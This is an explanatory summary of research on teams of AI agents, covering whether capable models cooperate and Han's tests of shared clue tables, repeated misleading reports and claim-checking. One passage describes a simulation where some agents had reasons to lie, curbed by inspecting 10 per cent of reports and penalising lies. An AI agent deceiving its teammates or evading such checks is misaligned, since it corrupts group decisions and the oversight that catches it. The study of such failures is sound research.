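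*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested whether agents would help one another when they shared a goal, were told to help, and lost nothing by helping. Across eight widely used models, capability didn't predict how much they cooperated. So even under these conditions, a more capable model isn't always a better teammate, but the results don't show that it is usually worse.

### What a stronger model can't repair

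Han argued that a group can hold all the information it needs and still fail, and tested which failures a stronger model could fix and which needed a change in how the team shared information. In one task, a team had to choose among 12 answers using 16 clue cards, and no agent saw enough cards to find the answer alone. The agents copied out their clues, and software checked the copies against the original cards and put them in a shared table.

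A team using this table and a model with 8 billion parameters beat a model with 70 billion parameters that didn't have the table by 58 percentage points, with both making the same number of calls. The table helped only if it contained enough clues. Three agents with two cards each were right 26 per cent of the time, but with four cards each they were right 96 per cent of the time. Four agents who divided all 16 cards between them were always right.

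A stronger model was no better than a weaker one at fixing shared mistakes. Han gave agents several reports that all repeated the same misleading clue. Voting, debating and asking again didn't fix the mistake, because the extra reports looked like independent support. Checking each claim against the original record let the smaller model beat the larger one by 68 points.

In a simulation where some agents had a reason to lie, the team needed a rule that penalised lying. Inspecting 10 per cent of reports raised accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent, a bigger improvement than giving the agents better information of their own. Penalties made no difference if inspectors couldn't tell whether a report was false.

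Stronger models fixed some failures. When the necessary information was available but disorganised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could work out which records were current and whose expertise to trust. It gained nothing from Han's rules for doing so, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained something and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. A rule that helps a team today may therefore become unnecessary after its models are upgraded. Organising the evidence more elaborately could even do harm. Given the same passages, models answered about 7 percentage points more questions correctly from a plain ordered list than from a more elaborate shared record.

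Han built most of these tasks to produce a particular failure, so they don't show how often real teams fail in each way. They do suggest a test, in which developers give one strong model all the evidence that the team's members hold between them. If the model solves the problem, the team probably needs a better way to share information. If it fails even with reliable evidence in a clear form, a stronger model would help more than better sharing.
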